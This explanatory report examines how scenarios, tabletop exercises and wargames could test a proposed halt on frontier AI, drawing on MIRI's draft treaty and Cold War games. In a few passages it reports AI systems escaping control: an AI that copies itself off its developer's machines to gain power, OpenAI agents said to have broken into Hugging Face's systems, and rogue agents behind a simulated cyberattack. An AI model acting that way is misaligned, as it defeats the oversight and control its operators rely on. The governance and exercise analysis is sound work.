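# Testing an AI halt with scenarios and wargames

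## What would an AI halt consist of, and which parts are untested?

An AI halt is an enforced stop to the development and deployment of dangerous artificial intelligence, in one country or across the world. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to prepare for one because they think AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. No such halt has taken place, so nobody knows how well one would work under strain. Military and diplomatic planners have long had the same problem with nuclear war. In place of experience, they use written scenarios, guided discussions of an imaginary crisis, wargames in which opposing teams make decisions, and practice inspections. How much planners could learn about a halt from these methods depends on what the halt consists of. One of the most detailed designs for a halt comes from the Machine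 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

### The halt and the off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, defines a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) that lasts until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority impose a halt on demand. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could also allow a government to stop only some activities, or to stop for months instead of decades.

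Governments could build an off switch without ever using it, which is much of its political appeal. People who disagree about whether AI threatens human survival might still agree that humanity should have the option of an AI halt.

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. The first, acute risk mitigation, is the emergency response to something like an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. They call this stage "not strictly necessary" because governments might choose to stop before any emergency. The second is a short-term pause of months to years, which gives governments time to build whatever a longer stop needs. The US might pause alone if its lead over China were big enough; otherwise both would have to pause together. The third is a long-term moratorium, which has to be global and could last years, decades or even centuries.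 Narrow AI for medicine or biology would continue during the moratorium, and one closely supervised international project might develop advanced AI slowly.

### A treaty on paper

In November 2025 the same team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has fifteen articles and aims to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The US and China would lead a coalition that other states join later. They would make up an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily tracking and checking.

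Members accept three main duties. They ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation (provisionally 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations) and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for smaller runs above a lower threshold. Within 120 days, they register every sizeable cluster of AI chips and gather the chips in declared facilities open to monitoring. They also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, make it much cheaper to train, or help someone evade the checks.

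The draft would mostly freeze AI progress while letting people keep using existing models, which makes it narrower than the halt in the May agenda. Scher and colleagues' reason for allowing continued use is that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to police its use as well as the training of new models, and that takes far more intrusive controls. Allowing continued use therefore works only if the halt starts before anyone trains such a model.

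The designers do not expect states to sign such a text without preparatory steps. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and hardware tracking, moves on to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, then to joint tests of verification methods, and ends with a binding agreement.

### Six working parts

Any halt needs a trigger. Barnett and Scher list possible "warning shots", among them a small disaster, an AI system slowly accumulating resources, and one that tries something its developers never intended and fails. The trigger could also be a measurement, such as a test result showing that a system can copy itself and keep running unaided. These tests are immature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 technical measures for readiness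 and rates capability thresholds "medium", meaning that significant work remains before anyone could rely on them. The agenda leaves open how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. A trigger that is too sensitive may stop a valuable industry for no good reason, and officials may stop trusting it after a few false alarms, while one that is not sensitive enough may go off only when a halt is no longer possible.

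The draft treaty avoids this problem. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues use the amount of computation as a stand-in, and the limits apply from the day the agreement takes effect. The trigger is therefore whatever persuades Washington and Beijing to sign. Companies have had to be more specific. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI staff who receive an alert must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A government facing an ambiguous report about a rival's data centre, or about its own most valuable company, might well demand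 proof from whoever wants to halt instead.

Someone must also have the authority to order a halt. Barnett and Scher ask, but do not answer, what a clear chain of command would look like for shutting down AI training or deployment inside the US, which agency should hold the power, and whether a president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could lawfully do it. The draft treaty is more specific about international authority. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can change the computation limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Each country would decide how the order passes from its head of state to the engineers in a data centre.

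A powerful AI system runs on many machines at once, so a shutdown order has, as Axios puts it, "no single plug to pull." Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple, technically, to shut down a system confined to data centres. They are much less sure about one that has spread to personal computers. For that case they mention cutting off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and large-scale cyberattacks, but they do not know whether even these would work. Barnett and Scher also ask whether a data centre has several independent ways of being turned off if the usual one fails. Open-weight models are harder to halt because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government could feasibly stop people from using the ones already released, so they aim only to prevent large modifications.

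Governments would enforce a halt mainly by monitoring chips. Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of chip shipments and the inspection of data centres as ready now. They rate the readiness of controls built into chips as low, meaning these lack even a working prototype, so the draft relies on inspectors with continuous physical access.

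It is unclear which chips the inspectors would have to monitor, and the answer would change as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate, until even ordinary home computers would need monitoring. This is their main argument for restricting research. The true rate may be much higher. An analysis from December 2025, listed on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog*, suggests that "catch-up" progress might be 60-fold a year.

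Barnett and Scher also ask what the "escalation ladder" for violations looks like, meaning the steps from a first suspicion to the use of force. In the draft's version, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. After that, the Council can order a short-notice "challenge inspection" or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb the facilities concerned. The inspection is the weak step because it requires consensus on the Council, which at first consists of only the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services, and the draft lets a state act on "credible evidence" and face the Council's review afterwards. It is impossible to tell from the text what a government would do if it strongly suspected a violation and the inspection was blocked.

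How the halt would end is the vaguest part. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), experts agreed that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They describe the details as "open to debate", and nobody has yet turned these conditions into a test with clear criteria for passing. Amending the treaty requires the consent of both powers, so either could keep the restrictions in the treaty indefinitely.

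Either could also withdraw. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, though a government determined to leave would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Barnett and Scher also ask how a halt could survive a change of government, and say it would have to be more durable than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

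### Law and policy in December 2026

No country has a halt regime, meaning the rules, bodies, monitoring and penalties that could start a halt and keep it going. In the US, the commitments in force are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

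Members of Congress have made three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a halt because it would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures, however, would take 18 months to start.

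Since August 2026, the European Commission has had compulsory powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Blocking a model from that market does not stop its maker from training a successor outside the EU. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The compact is a proposal for negotiation and has no agreed text.

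*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another in September 2026. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most detailed plan. It would give outside evaluators offices and badges inside the companies, and it calls for coordination among governments, including authoritarian ones. These pledges cover a slowdown rather than a halt, and they include no mechanism to enforce either.

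### The dispute over halting

Supporters of a halt argue that nobody can say at what point AI becomes too dangerous to control, that a mistake might be irreversible, and that no company or country can safely stop alone while others go on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Opponents can answer that the harm from a halt is more certain than the harm it prevents. A halt would delay medical and economic benefits, give up the American lead, expose commercial and military secrets to foreign inspectors, and give governments surveillance powers over chips and researchers that an authoritarian could abuse.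 The MIRI researchers acknowledge all these drawbacks but argue that racing ahead is worse, partly because whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold more power than any inspectorate. Some critics prefer to build defences against AI-enabled attacks, or to pause briefly and let AI systems do the alignment research. Others doubt that a halt could happen at all. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles even to a slowdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the treaty paper, still write that the political will does not exist. Much of this disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which no exercise can settle. Exercises might help show whether officials would recognise a trigger, obey an order or tolerate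 a blocked inspection, because these are questions about behaviour.

### From open questions to exercises

Engineers can test a tamper-proof camera or a location tracker in a laboratory, but not a chain of command or the patience of a government that thinks its rival is cheating. Barnett and Scher suggest that "scenario planning, war-gaming, and similar approaches" might help clarify what an off switch would look like. The suggestion is one line in an agenda of about 400 research questions, and they tag it "NC", meaning that it is not concrete enough to be a specific project. They don't specify the players, a crisis to play through, or a result that would count against the design. By November 2025, Scher and colleagues had gone slightly further, including scenario-based preparation for AI incidents in a list of steps that the US government could take immediately.

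## How do scenario planning, tabletop exercises and wargames work?

Planners have four main ways to examine a plan they cannot try out. In scenario planning, they judge it against several different futures. In exploratory modelling, a computer tests it under thousands of sets of assumptions. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles talk through a crisis, and in a wargame, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. RAND, a research institute in California that began by advising the US Air Force, did much to develop all four.

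### Scenario planning

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, wrote imaginary accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Pierre Wack brought the approach to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. He was working at Shell's French subsidiary when his team came across Kahn's scenarios, according to Harvard Business Review (2013).

At the time, Shell planned from forecasts. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which works until a large change makes a company's whole strategy obsolete. His team's first alternative combined two uncertainties about France, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the government would keep favouring French oil companies. The four resulting futures were little help because each pointed to an obvious strategy, and the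 strategies conflicted. A later set, written for Shell's top managers, was internally consistent and covered a wide range of oil prices and growth rates, but the managers could not see what to do with it.

Wack came to regard such "first-generation" scenarios as a way to learn about a problem before writing better ones, which depended on separating what was uncertain from what was already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, towns downstream will flood some days later, and anyone who knows about the rain can predict the flood. Wack called such outcomes predetermined elements. To find them in the oil market, his team asked what each producing country would want. They expected that within about five years Iran would be pumping oil faster than the industry was finding it there, so its government would have a reason to stop expanding production and raise the price instead.

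The full scenario planning procedure starts with a decision. Planners list the forces that bear on it, set aside those that are already settled, and work out what each important actor would want. They then write a few consistent stories about how the unsettled forces could play out, and check how the decision would fare in each. This produces a list of the conditions under which the plan fails and, ideally, a revised plan that fails less often. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), an article in California Management Review, stresses that the stories are not "projections, predictions, or preferences."

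Scenario planning owes much of its fame to the 1973 oil crisis. Wack says it had prepared Shell's managers for the crisis, though not for its exact timing. The historian Madureira agrees that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland guessed almost correctly what was coming. But *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study based on Shell's scenario archives, argues that Wack's followers turned the episode into a myth. It also argues that Shell used its scenarios to influence people outside the company, for instance by showing the first ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Even if Wack's account is right, one success isn't enough to show how often the method works.

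### Four futures for a halt

Suppose the US and China have signed a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, and planners want to know which enforcement rule to rely on. The AI chips already sold and the open-weight models already downloaded are predetermined, because they will exist in every future. Two important uncertainties are whether political support for the halt lasts or fades and whether cheating is visible or hidden.

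The planners compare two rules. Under the penalty rule, the two governments vote on sanctions after someone proves a violation. Under the permit rule, a large cluster of chips may run only if inspectors from both countries renew its permit every month. The permit lapses if the inspectors cannot get in or cannot account for every chip.

| Future | What happens | Penalty rule | Permit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
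| Support lasts, cheating visible | Inspectors catch a company training too large a model, and both governments want to punish it | Works | Works |
| Support lasts, cheating hidden | Someone moves chips from a registered site to a secret one | Fails, because nobody can prove a violation | Helps, because missing chips are enough to end the permit |
| Support fades, cheating visible | Everyone can see the violation, but one government blocks the vote | Fails | Works without a vote, until a government openly overrides it |
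| Support fades, cheating hidden | Chips disappear and neither government wants to ask where they went | Fails | Slows the collapse, because either country's inspectors can still refuse to sign |

Only the permit rule is useful in all four futures. It requires neither proof of guilt, which is hard to get when cheating is hidden, nor a fresh decision to punish, which is hard to get when support fades. It cannot hold a government that is determined to leave, but that government would have to throw out the inspectors or ignore an expired permit, and either would warn the other side. The rule could also let a dispute over paperwork shut down a harmless data centre, and each country could withhold signatures to extract concessions on something else.

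By Wack's standards this is a first-generation set, because it treats fading support as an event outside anyone's control. He would next ask who wants the halt to end. Monthly permits would cost data-centre owners money from the first day, so planners should expect those owners to lobby against the rule in every future. The rule that works in all four futures might therefore make the two bad ones more likely. A planner could respond by compensating the owners or making inspections cheaper, and then go through the table again.

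### Exploratory modelling

Two yes-or-no uncertainties give four possible futures, and each additional one doubles the number. The research group Convergence Analysis says people can reason through the combinations by hand for up to about four to six uncertainties. It cites one study of AI risk whose 14 uncertainties, most of them with several possible values, combine into more than 15 million futures.

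Most planners therefore discard the great majority of possible futures. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started with 25 uncertainties and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question. One was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, would sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 512 combinations of answers. The researchers threw out those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They dropped every future in which the US and China race each other before AI can greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that governments would not make AI a security priority until then. A planner who thinks governments might race out of fear of that breakthrough would have kept those futures, which matter for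 a halt.

Exploratory modelling lets analysts make that choice later. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes RAND's version, robust decision making, in which analysts stress-test a plan over a wide range of plausible futures and identify those in which it misses its goals. They first write a simple model that links the plan and a set of assumptions to an outcome, and decide what counts as success. A computer then runs the model for every combination of assumptions. The analysts look for what the failures have in common, change the plan, and run the model again.

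A small model can show how this works for a halt. Suppose the largest cluster anyone could hide from inspectors can supply only 1/*R* of the computation needed to train a dangerous model, and better methods divide the computation needed by *g* each year. The hidden cluster becomes big enough after *T* years, when *g*ᵀ = *R*, so *T* = log *R* ÷ log *g*. The table gives *T* for three values each of *R* and *g*. The threefold rate is an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and the 60-fold rate is an estimate from MIRI's blog. The lowest rate, 1.2, represents a world where restrictions on research mostly work.

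| Yearly gain from better methods (*g*) | *R* = 10 | *R* = 100 | *R* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 12.6 | 25.3 | 50.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If success means keeping dangerous training out of reach for ten years, the halt succeeds only in the top row. At the threefold rate, inspectors who could find clusters ten times smaller would gain about two years. Restrictions on research would gain far more, if they worked. The permit rule worked in all four futures above but fails in most of this table, because the table includes technical progress and those futures did not. The model also leaves out a great deal. For example, it assumes that a hidden cluster never grows and that a secret project learns of every improvement immediately. A serious study would vary those assumptions too, and might run the model many thousands of times.

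### Tabletop exercises and the "Day After" format

Unlike scenario planning, which an analyst can do alone, a tabletop exercise needs a group of people who have to agree on what to do. Organisers write a crisis scenario, recruit people who know the jobs involved, and give each of them a role. A facilitator describes the situation and asks for a decision. The organisers may then introduce an inject, new information such as an intelligence report, to see whether the group changes its mind. Notetakers record what people argue about and what they decide, and the organisers turn the notes into a report.

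RAND's best-known format dates from the early 1990s. The Soviet Union had just broken up, it was unclear who would end up controlling its nuclear weapons, and the US Air Force wanted to know how the country should respond as more states acquired them. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, put more than 200 officials, military officers, analysts and journalists through crises set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Groups of six to twelve people acted as advisers to the president, and each exercise had three steps:

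1. On "The Day Of", something changes the nuclear balance, and the group writes the president a memo recommending a response.
2. On "The Day After", somebody has used a nuclear weapon in the same crisis, and the group writes another memo.
3. For "The Day Before", the group goes back months or years and asks what the US could have done to prevent the crisis or soften its effects.

By the time a group reaches the last step, it has twice had to choose from whatever options were left, so it has a good idea of what was missing. The format therefore suits planning for an off switch, which governments would have to build before a crisis.

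Millot and colleagues had considered other methods. A review of published work would have covered only people who publish. Interviews would have taken too long. They rejected a questionnaire partly because results in percentages might look more precise than they were. They also considered a game with one team playing the US and another playing a new nuclear power, but each game might have unfolded differently, which would have made the groups' answers hard to compare. Running the games would also have distracted the researchers from watching the players.

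To make groups' responses comparable, the exercise follows a fixed script, so the weapon goes off in the second step however wise a group's first memo is. The format can therefore show what a group wants to do and what it wishes it had, but not whether its choice would have worked. For example, players who order a halt in the first step will not find out whether anyone obeys.

RAND soon applied the format to other subjects. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) used it to study cyberattack in *Strategic Information Warfare*. They ran the exercise six times in five months, revising it as they went. They had sketched four possible crises and chosen one in the Persian Gulf because senior officials were likely to find it credible. The main alternative, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, would have been less familiar to the players and riskier to develop in the time available. Organisers of a halt exercise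 would also be tempted to choose a crisis that officials already recognise, such as a big cyberattack, over a slower or stranger one that might be a better test.

The current series concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play senior members of the National Security Council, 12 to 18 months in the future, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In one scenario, the first turn begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out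 the attack. They then look back at their earlier advice, and some groups also go through the old "Day Before" step.

The researchers compare the notes from several runs and produce three lists: the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wanted, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, that need to be written. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), who ran a scenario about biological risks in the same series, listed better disease surveillance and early warning among the capabilities. The lists are useful to a government deciding what to build, but players don't have to show that what they asked for would help.

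### Wargames

In a wargame, the players face an opponent. Organisers divide them into teams that represent governments or other parties, and usually put the teams in separate rooms. Each team gets its own briefing, which may be incomplete or wrong. The teams decide on their moves and send them to a control group, which works out what happens and tells each team only what it would plausibly have learned. The teams then move again. Afterwards, everyone meets to compare what they thought was going on.

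The opening situation is a written scenario, and the players' decisions determine what happens next. *How Nuclear War Might Start* (Digby, Millot and Schwabe, 1988) contains a collection of these scenarios, written at the request of a Pentagon office that wanted more variety in official games. One American game, in April 1964, lasted four days and tested proposed strategies for an escalating conflict in Vietnam, according to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets*. Three teams of about 15 people, drawn from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies, made two moves each.

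Sigma I-64 used free adjudication, in which experts decide the results of each move as they see fit. The alternative is rigid adjudication, in which written rules, tables or dice determine the results. Rules are consistent and easy to inspect, but they cover only the moves the designer expected. Experts can handle a surprising move, but the result then depends on what they believe. Many games mix the two.

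Adjudication limits what a wargame can show about a halt. Suppose one team hides 10,000 chips and another sends inspectors. Somebody running the game has to decide whether the inspectors find the chips, and that decision adds no evidence about how well inspections work. Engineers have to test that in field trials. The game can show what the teams do next, such as whether the accusers go public, or whether the accused offer another visit or threaten to leave.

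Other design choices also matter. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that two divisions at RAND built competing political wargames in the 1950s because the mathematicians and the social scientists disagreed about how to represent politics, psychology and culture. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, examined how a game's structure and flow of information affected what players decided. One way to isolate the effect of a single factor is to change it and play again, and Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a game for that purpose. This method takes many people, because players who have seen the crisis know what is coming and should be replaced for each rerun.

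The Cold War suited wargames unusually well. The blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) points out that two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, so the control group could play the remaining countries. The stakes were also high enough, and time short enough, that top leaders would make the decisions themselves. A halt negotiated by the US and China would likewise have two main parties. But its success would also depend on AI companies, chip makers and other governments, and if the control group played all of them, the organisers would decide much of the outcome.

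### Discovering, testing, training and persuading

People run exercises for four purposes, and the same script can serve more than one. An exercise meant to discover problems can be loosely structured, because nobody yet knows what to look for. Millot and colleagues called theirs "fundamentally exploratory". To find problems with an AI halt, organisers might give officials an ambiguous report of a dangerous AI system and write down everything the officials ask for.

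A test needs a specific plan and advance agreement on what result would count as failure. For instance, officials could work through the draft treaty's complaint procedure to see whether inspectors would arrive before a cheater could empty the building. Without that agreement, the plan's supporters can explain away any result as a lesson learned.

Training exercises prepare people to carry out an existing plan. Staff might practise passing on a shutdown order until they can do it quickly at three in the morning. The exercise succeeds if they get better at it, even if nobody learns anything new about the plan. A discovery exercise can later become a training exercise. Millot and colleagues, for example, published materials for their exercise in a separate volume so that teachers could run it.

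Persuasion is harder to spot because organisers seldom advertise it. In the cyberattack exercises, most groups took the threat more seriously at the end than at the beginning. Molander and colleagues say they packed the most severe threats they found into one short crisis, so the change may be due as much to the script as to the danger. Exercises often have mixed purposes. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and also urges governments to act immediately. Using an exercise to get officials' attention is legitimate, but their alarm afterwards is poor evidence that the crisis is likely or that a proposed halt would work.

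### Schelling's argument, and the missing probability

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize for work on conflict and cooperation, was debating the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games with colleagues at RAND by 1964. He gave his best-known argument for them in a 1987 essay, which the blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. He wrote that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not want to propose seriously. To argue that games can also produce insights that ordinary analysis could not, he offered what he called an impossibility theorem: however rigorous or imaginative people are, they cannot "draw up a list" of the things that would never occur to them.

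An opponent can supply some of those things. The designer of a halt may block every way to cheat that they can think of, but a player on the other team, who wants to win and has different experience, may find another, and the designer then has to respond to it. Players also discover that others misunderstand them. A player acting as president might announce a pause in AI development to show goodwill, and then learn that the other team took it as cover for a secret project.

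Showing the plan to a few critics would also help, but critics can stop at the first flaw, while a player has to deal with the other side's reply and try again. This argument applies less well to the "Day After" format, where colleagues may surprise one another but nobody is trying to beat them. Schelling's own theorem also implies that a group of players can't list things that would never occur to any of them, and they could miss many if they all come from the same few agencies and think tanks.

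A move in a game is possible, at least in the opinion of whoever made it, but none of these methods can establish how likely it is in real life. Planners choose scenarios that are plausible and different from one another, so four scenarios do not each have a 25% chance of happening. Similarly, three of the nine results in the table of hidden clusters exceed ten years, but this does not mean that a halt has a one-in-three chance of lasting that long, because adding another row with fast progress would lower the fraction without changing the real chance. Millot and colleagues had more than 200 participants and still disclaimed any "statistical relevance" for their findings.

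A government deciding whether a halt is worthwhile still needs some idea of the odds, either from forecasters or from its own judgement. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios to work out which questions to ask forecasters. In the example above, the most valuable forecast would be of how fast AI methods will improve under a ban on research. But forecasters may not agree. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, and still disagreed about as much as they had at the start.

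## What did crisis wargames teach nuclear and security policy?

American officials played crisis wargames throughout the Cold War, and the government has since declassified some of the records. Historians can use them to compare what happened in the games with what the government did next. The records also show how officials behaved when they faced a drastic choice in a game, which is relevant to an AI halt because no leader has yet had to order one.

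### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

In early 1964 the US government feared that its ally South Vietnam would fall to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, thought that a credible threat of bombing could stop them. He argued that North Vietnam's leaders would call off the insurgents to protect the factories they had built.

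A small group of intelligence officers studied Rostow's plan for about two weeks and reported in March that it would not work, according to *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* by Harold Ford, a CIA officer who worked on Vietnam at the time. They thought North Vietnam cared more about controlling the whole country than about its factories, and would respond to escalation by escalating too. They also warned that once bombing began, the US would find it much harder to back out. Ford describes the report's impact as "nil".

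Less than three weeks later, the Pentagon's gaming agency tested much the same strategy in the four-day SIGMA I-64 game. The blue team played the US and South Vietnam, the red team played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a yellow team played China. Most players were middle-ranking, from lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, and Ford recalls that some of the blue team firmly believed in victory through air power. Blue bombed the North, and Red took heavy damage but kept increasing its military pressure on the South. By the end, the US could either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or start backing down and lose prestige.

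Senior officers came to criticise the game on its last day. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously claimed that someone had rigged it. Two CIA officers who had played made nearly the opposite complaint in a private letter to their director, John McCone. They wrote that many players had made "facile assumptions" about what bombing could do, given that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from inside South Vietnam. They also thought the players had badly underestimated how Congress and the public would react. The two officers wanted the government to know beforehand what bombing might lead to, but they did not oppose it outright.

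SIGMA I-64 was one of ten games in a series run between 1962 and 1967, and some of the others had much more senior players, such as the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Schneider and Ganz (2024) find in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the games kept reaching the same result even though the players, rules and scenarios changed. In the first game, which began as a crisis in Laos, the red team said it meant to win even if that took years, while the blue team seemed to want only to avoid losing.

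The US began sustained bombing of the North in March 1965 and landed Marines at Da Nang six days later. The introductory talk in *To War or Not to War*, an event published by the Hoover Institution in 2024, credited the games with "almost clairvoyant accuracy". In the games, bombing started in early spring 1965 and the Marines landed on 26 February, ten days before the real landing. These dates are weaker evidence of foresight than they look, because in March 1964 the president had already ordered planners to prepare for graduated attacks on the North at 30 days' notice. Officials who played a bombing campaign were therefore partly acting out their own plans. It is more impressive that North Vietnam kept fighting in the games, because the blue team had expected it to give in.

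Even that result was less independent than it seems. Americans played North Vietnam, and other Americans decided how much damage the bombs did. Many of the participants came from the intelligence agencies, whose analysts already doubted the plan. The main conclusion was also already in the March report, which did not rely on a game. This counts a little against Schelling's argument that games produce ideas ordinary analysis would miss.

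McCone and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, recorded that the games had made them less confident in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why the US was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown they would be ineffective. But Ball had also seen part of the March report, so it is hard to say how much the game added to his doubts.

The warning did not change the decision. Ford knew of no effect on planning, and the real air campaign somewhat resembled the blue team's. Bundy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, were two of the people best placed to pass the warning on to President Johnson, but both dismissed the games, as did LeMay. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to Johnson.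 H.R. McMaster, a historian of the war and former national security adviser, told the Hoover Institution audience that Johnson made decisions over Tuesday lunches with a few advisers, and that McNamara dominated the group.

An exercise on an AI halt could meet the same response. Suppose that in a game, sanctions fail to stop a cheating government from training a dangerous model. Officials who favour sanctions can say the umpires were biased, and they may have a point, because the umpires decided what the sanctions achieved. Any advance agreement on what counts as failure should therefore cover the umpires' assumptions too. LeMay's complaint would have been much easier to judge if the Air Force had first agreed on how much damage its bombers could do.

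The comparison is imperfect because bombing had powerful supporters by April 1964, so the finding that it would fail was unwelcome. An AI halt has few powerful supporters, and officials might readily accept a game in which it fails but look for faults in one that suggests a halt is needed.

### Proud Prophet and the limited strike

Schelling wanted to run a superpower crisis game under President Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it. Schelling got another chance in November 1981, when he met Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary. They agreed on a game that would test existing war plans, above all NATO's plans for defending Western Europe. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, describes what followed in detail.

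Proud Prophet began on 13 June 1983, ran around the clock for 12 days and involved several hundred people. The blue team followed NATO doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war, while the red team followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final American decisions in secret, through stand-ins. Weinberger worried that his presence would change how people played, or that the Soviet Union would learn of it at a tense time. Schelling ran the control team.

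NATO doctrine had three stages. The alliance would first defend itself with conventional weapons. If that failed, it would escalate deliberately, using a few nuclear weapons to show that it was serious while holding back the rest. American planners assumed that the Soviet Union would then accept a ceasefire. The last stage was an all-out nuclear attack.

The game went through all three. It opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, which NATO took four days to trace. Soviet forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they began breaking through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team responded in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, followed by strategic weapons against military targets. Those strategic strikes also damaged cities. The two sides explained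 their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered the all-out attack, and the imaginary war killed half a billion people.

Paul Bracken, a political scientist who chronicled the game, says it changed American planning. In *The Second Nuclear Age*, he writes that Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out many strategic ideas as irresponsible or beyond what US forces could do. By his account, these included using nuclear weapons early and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.

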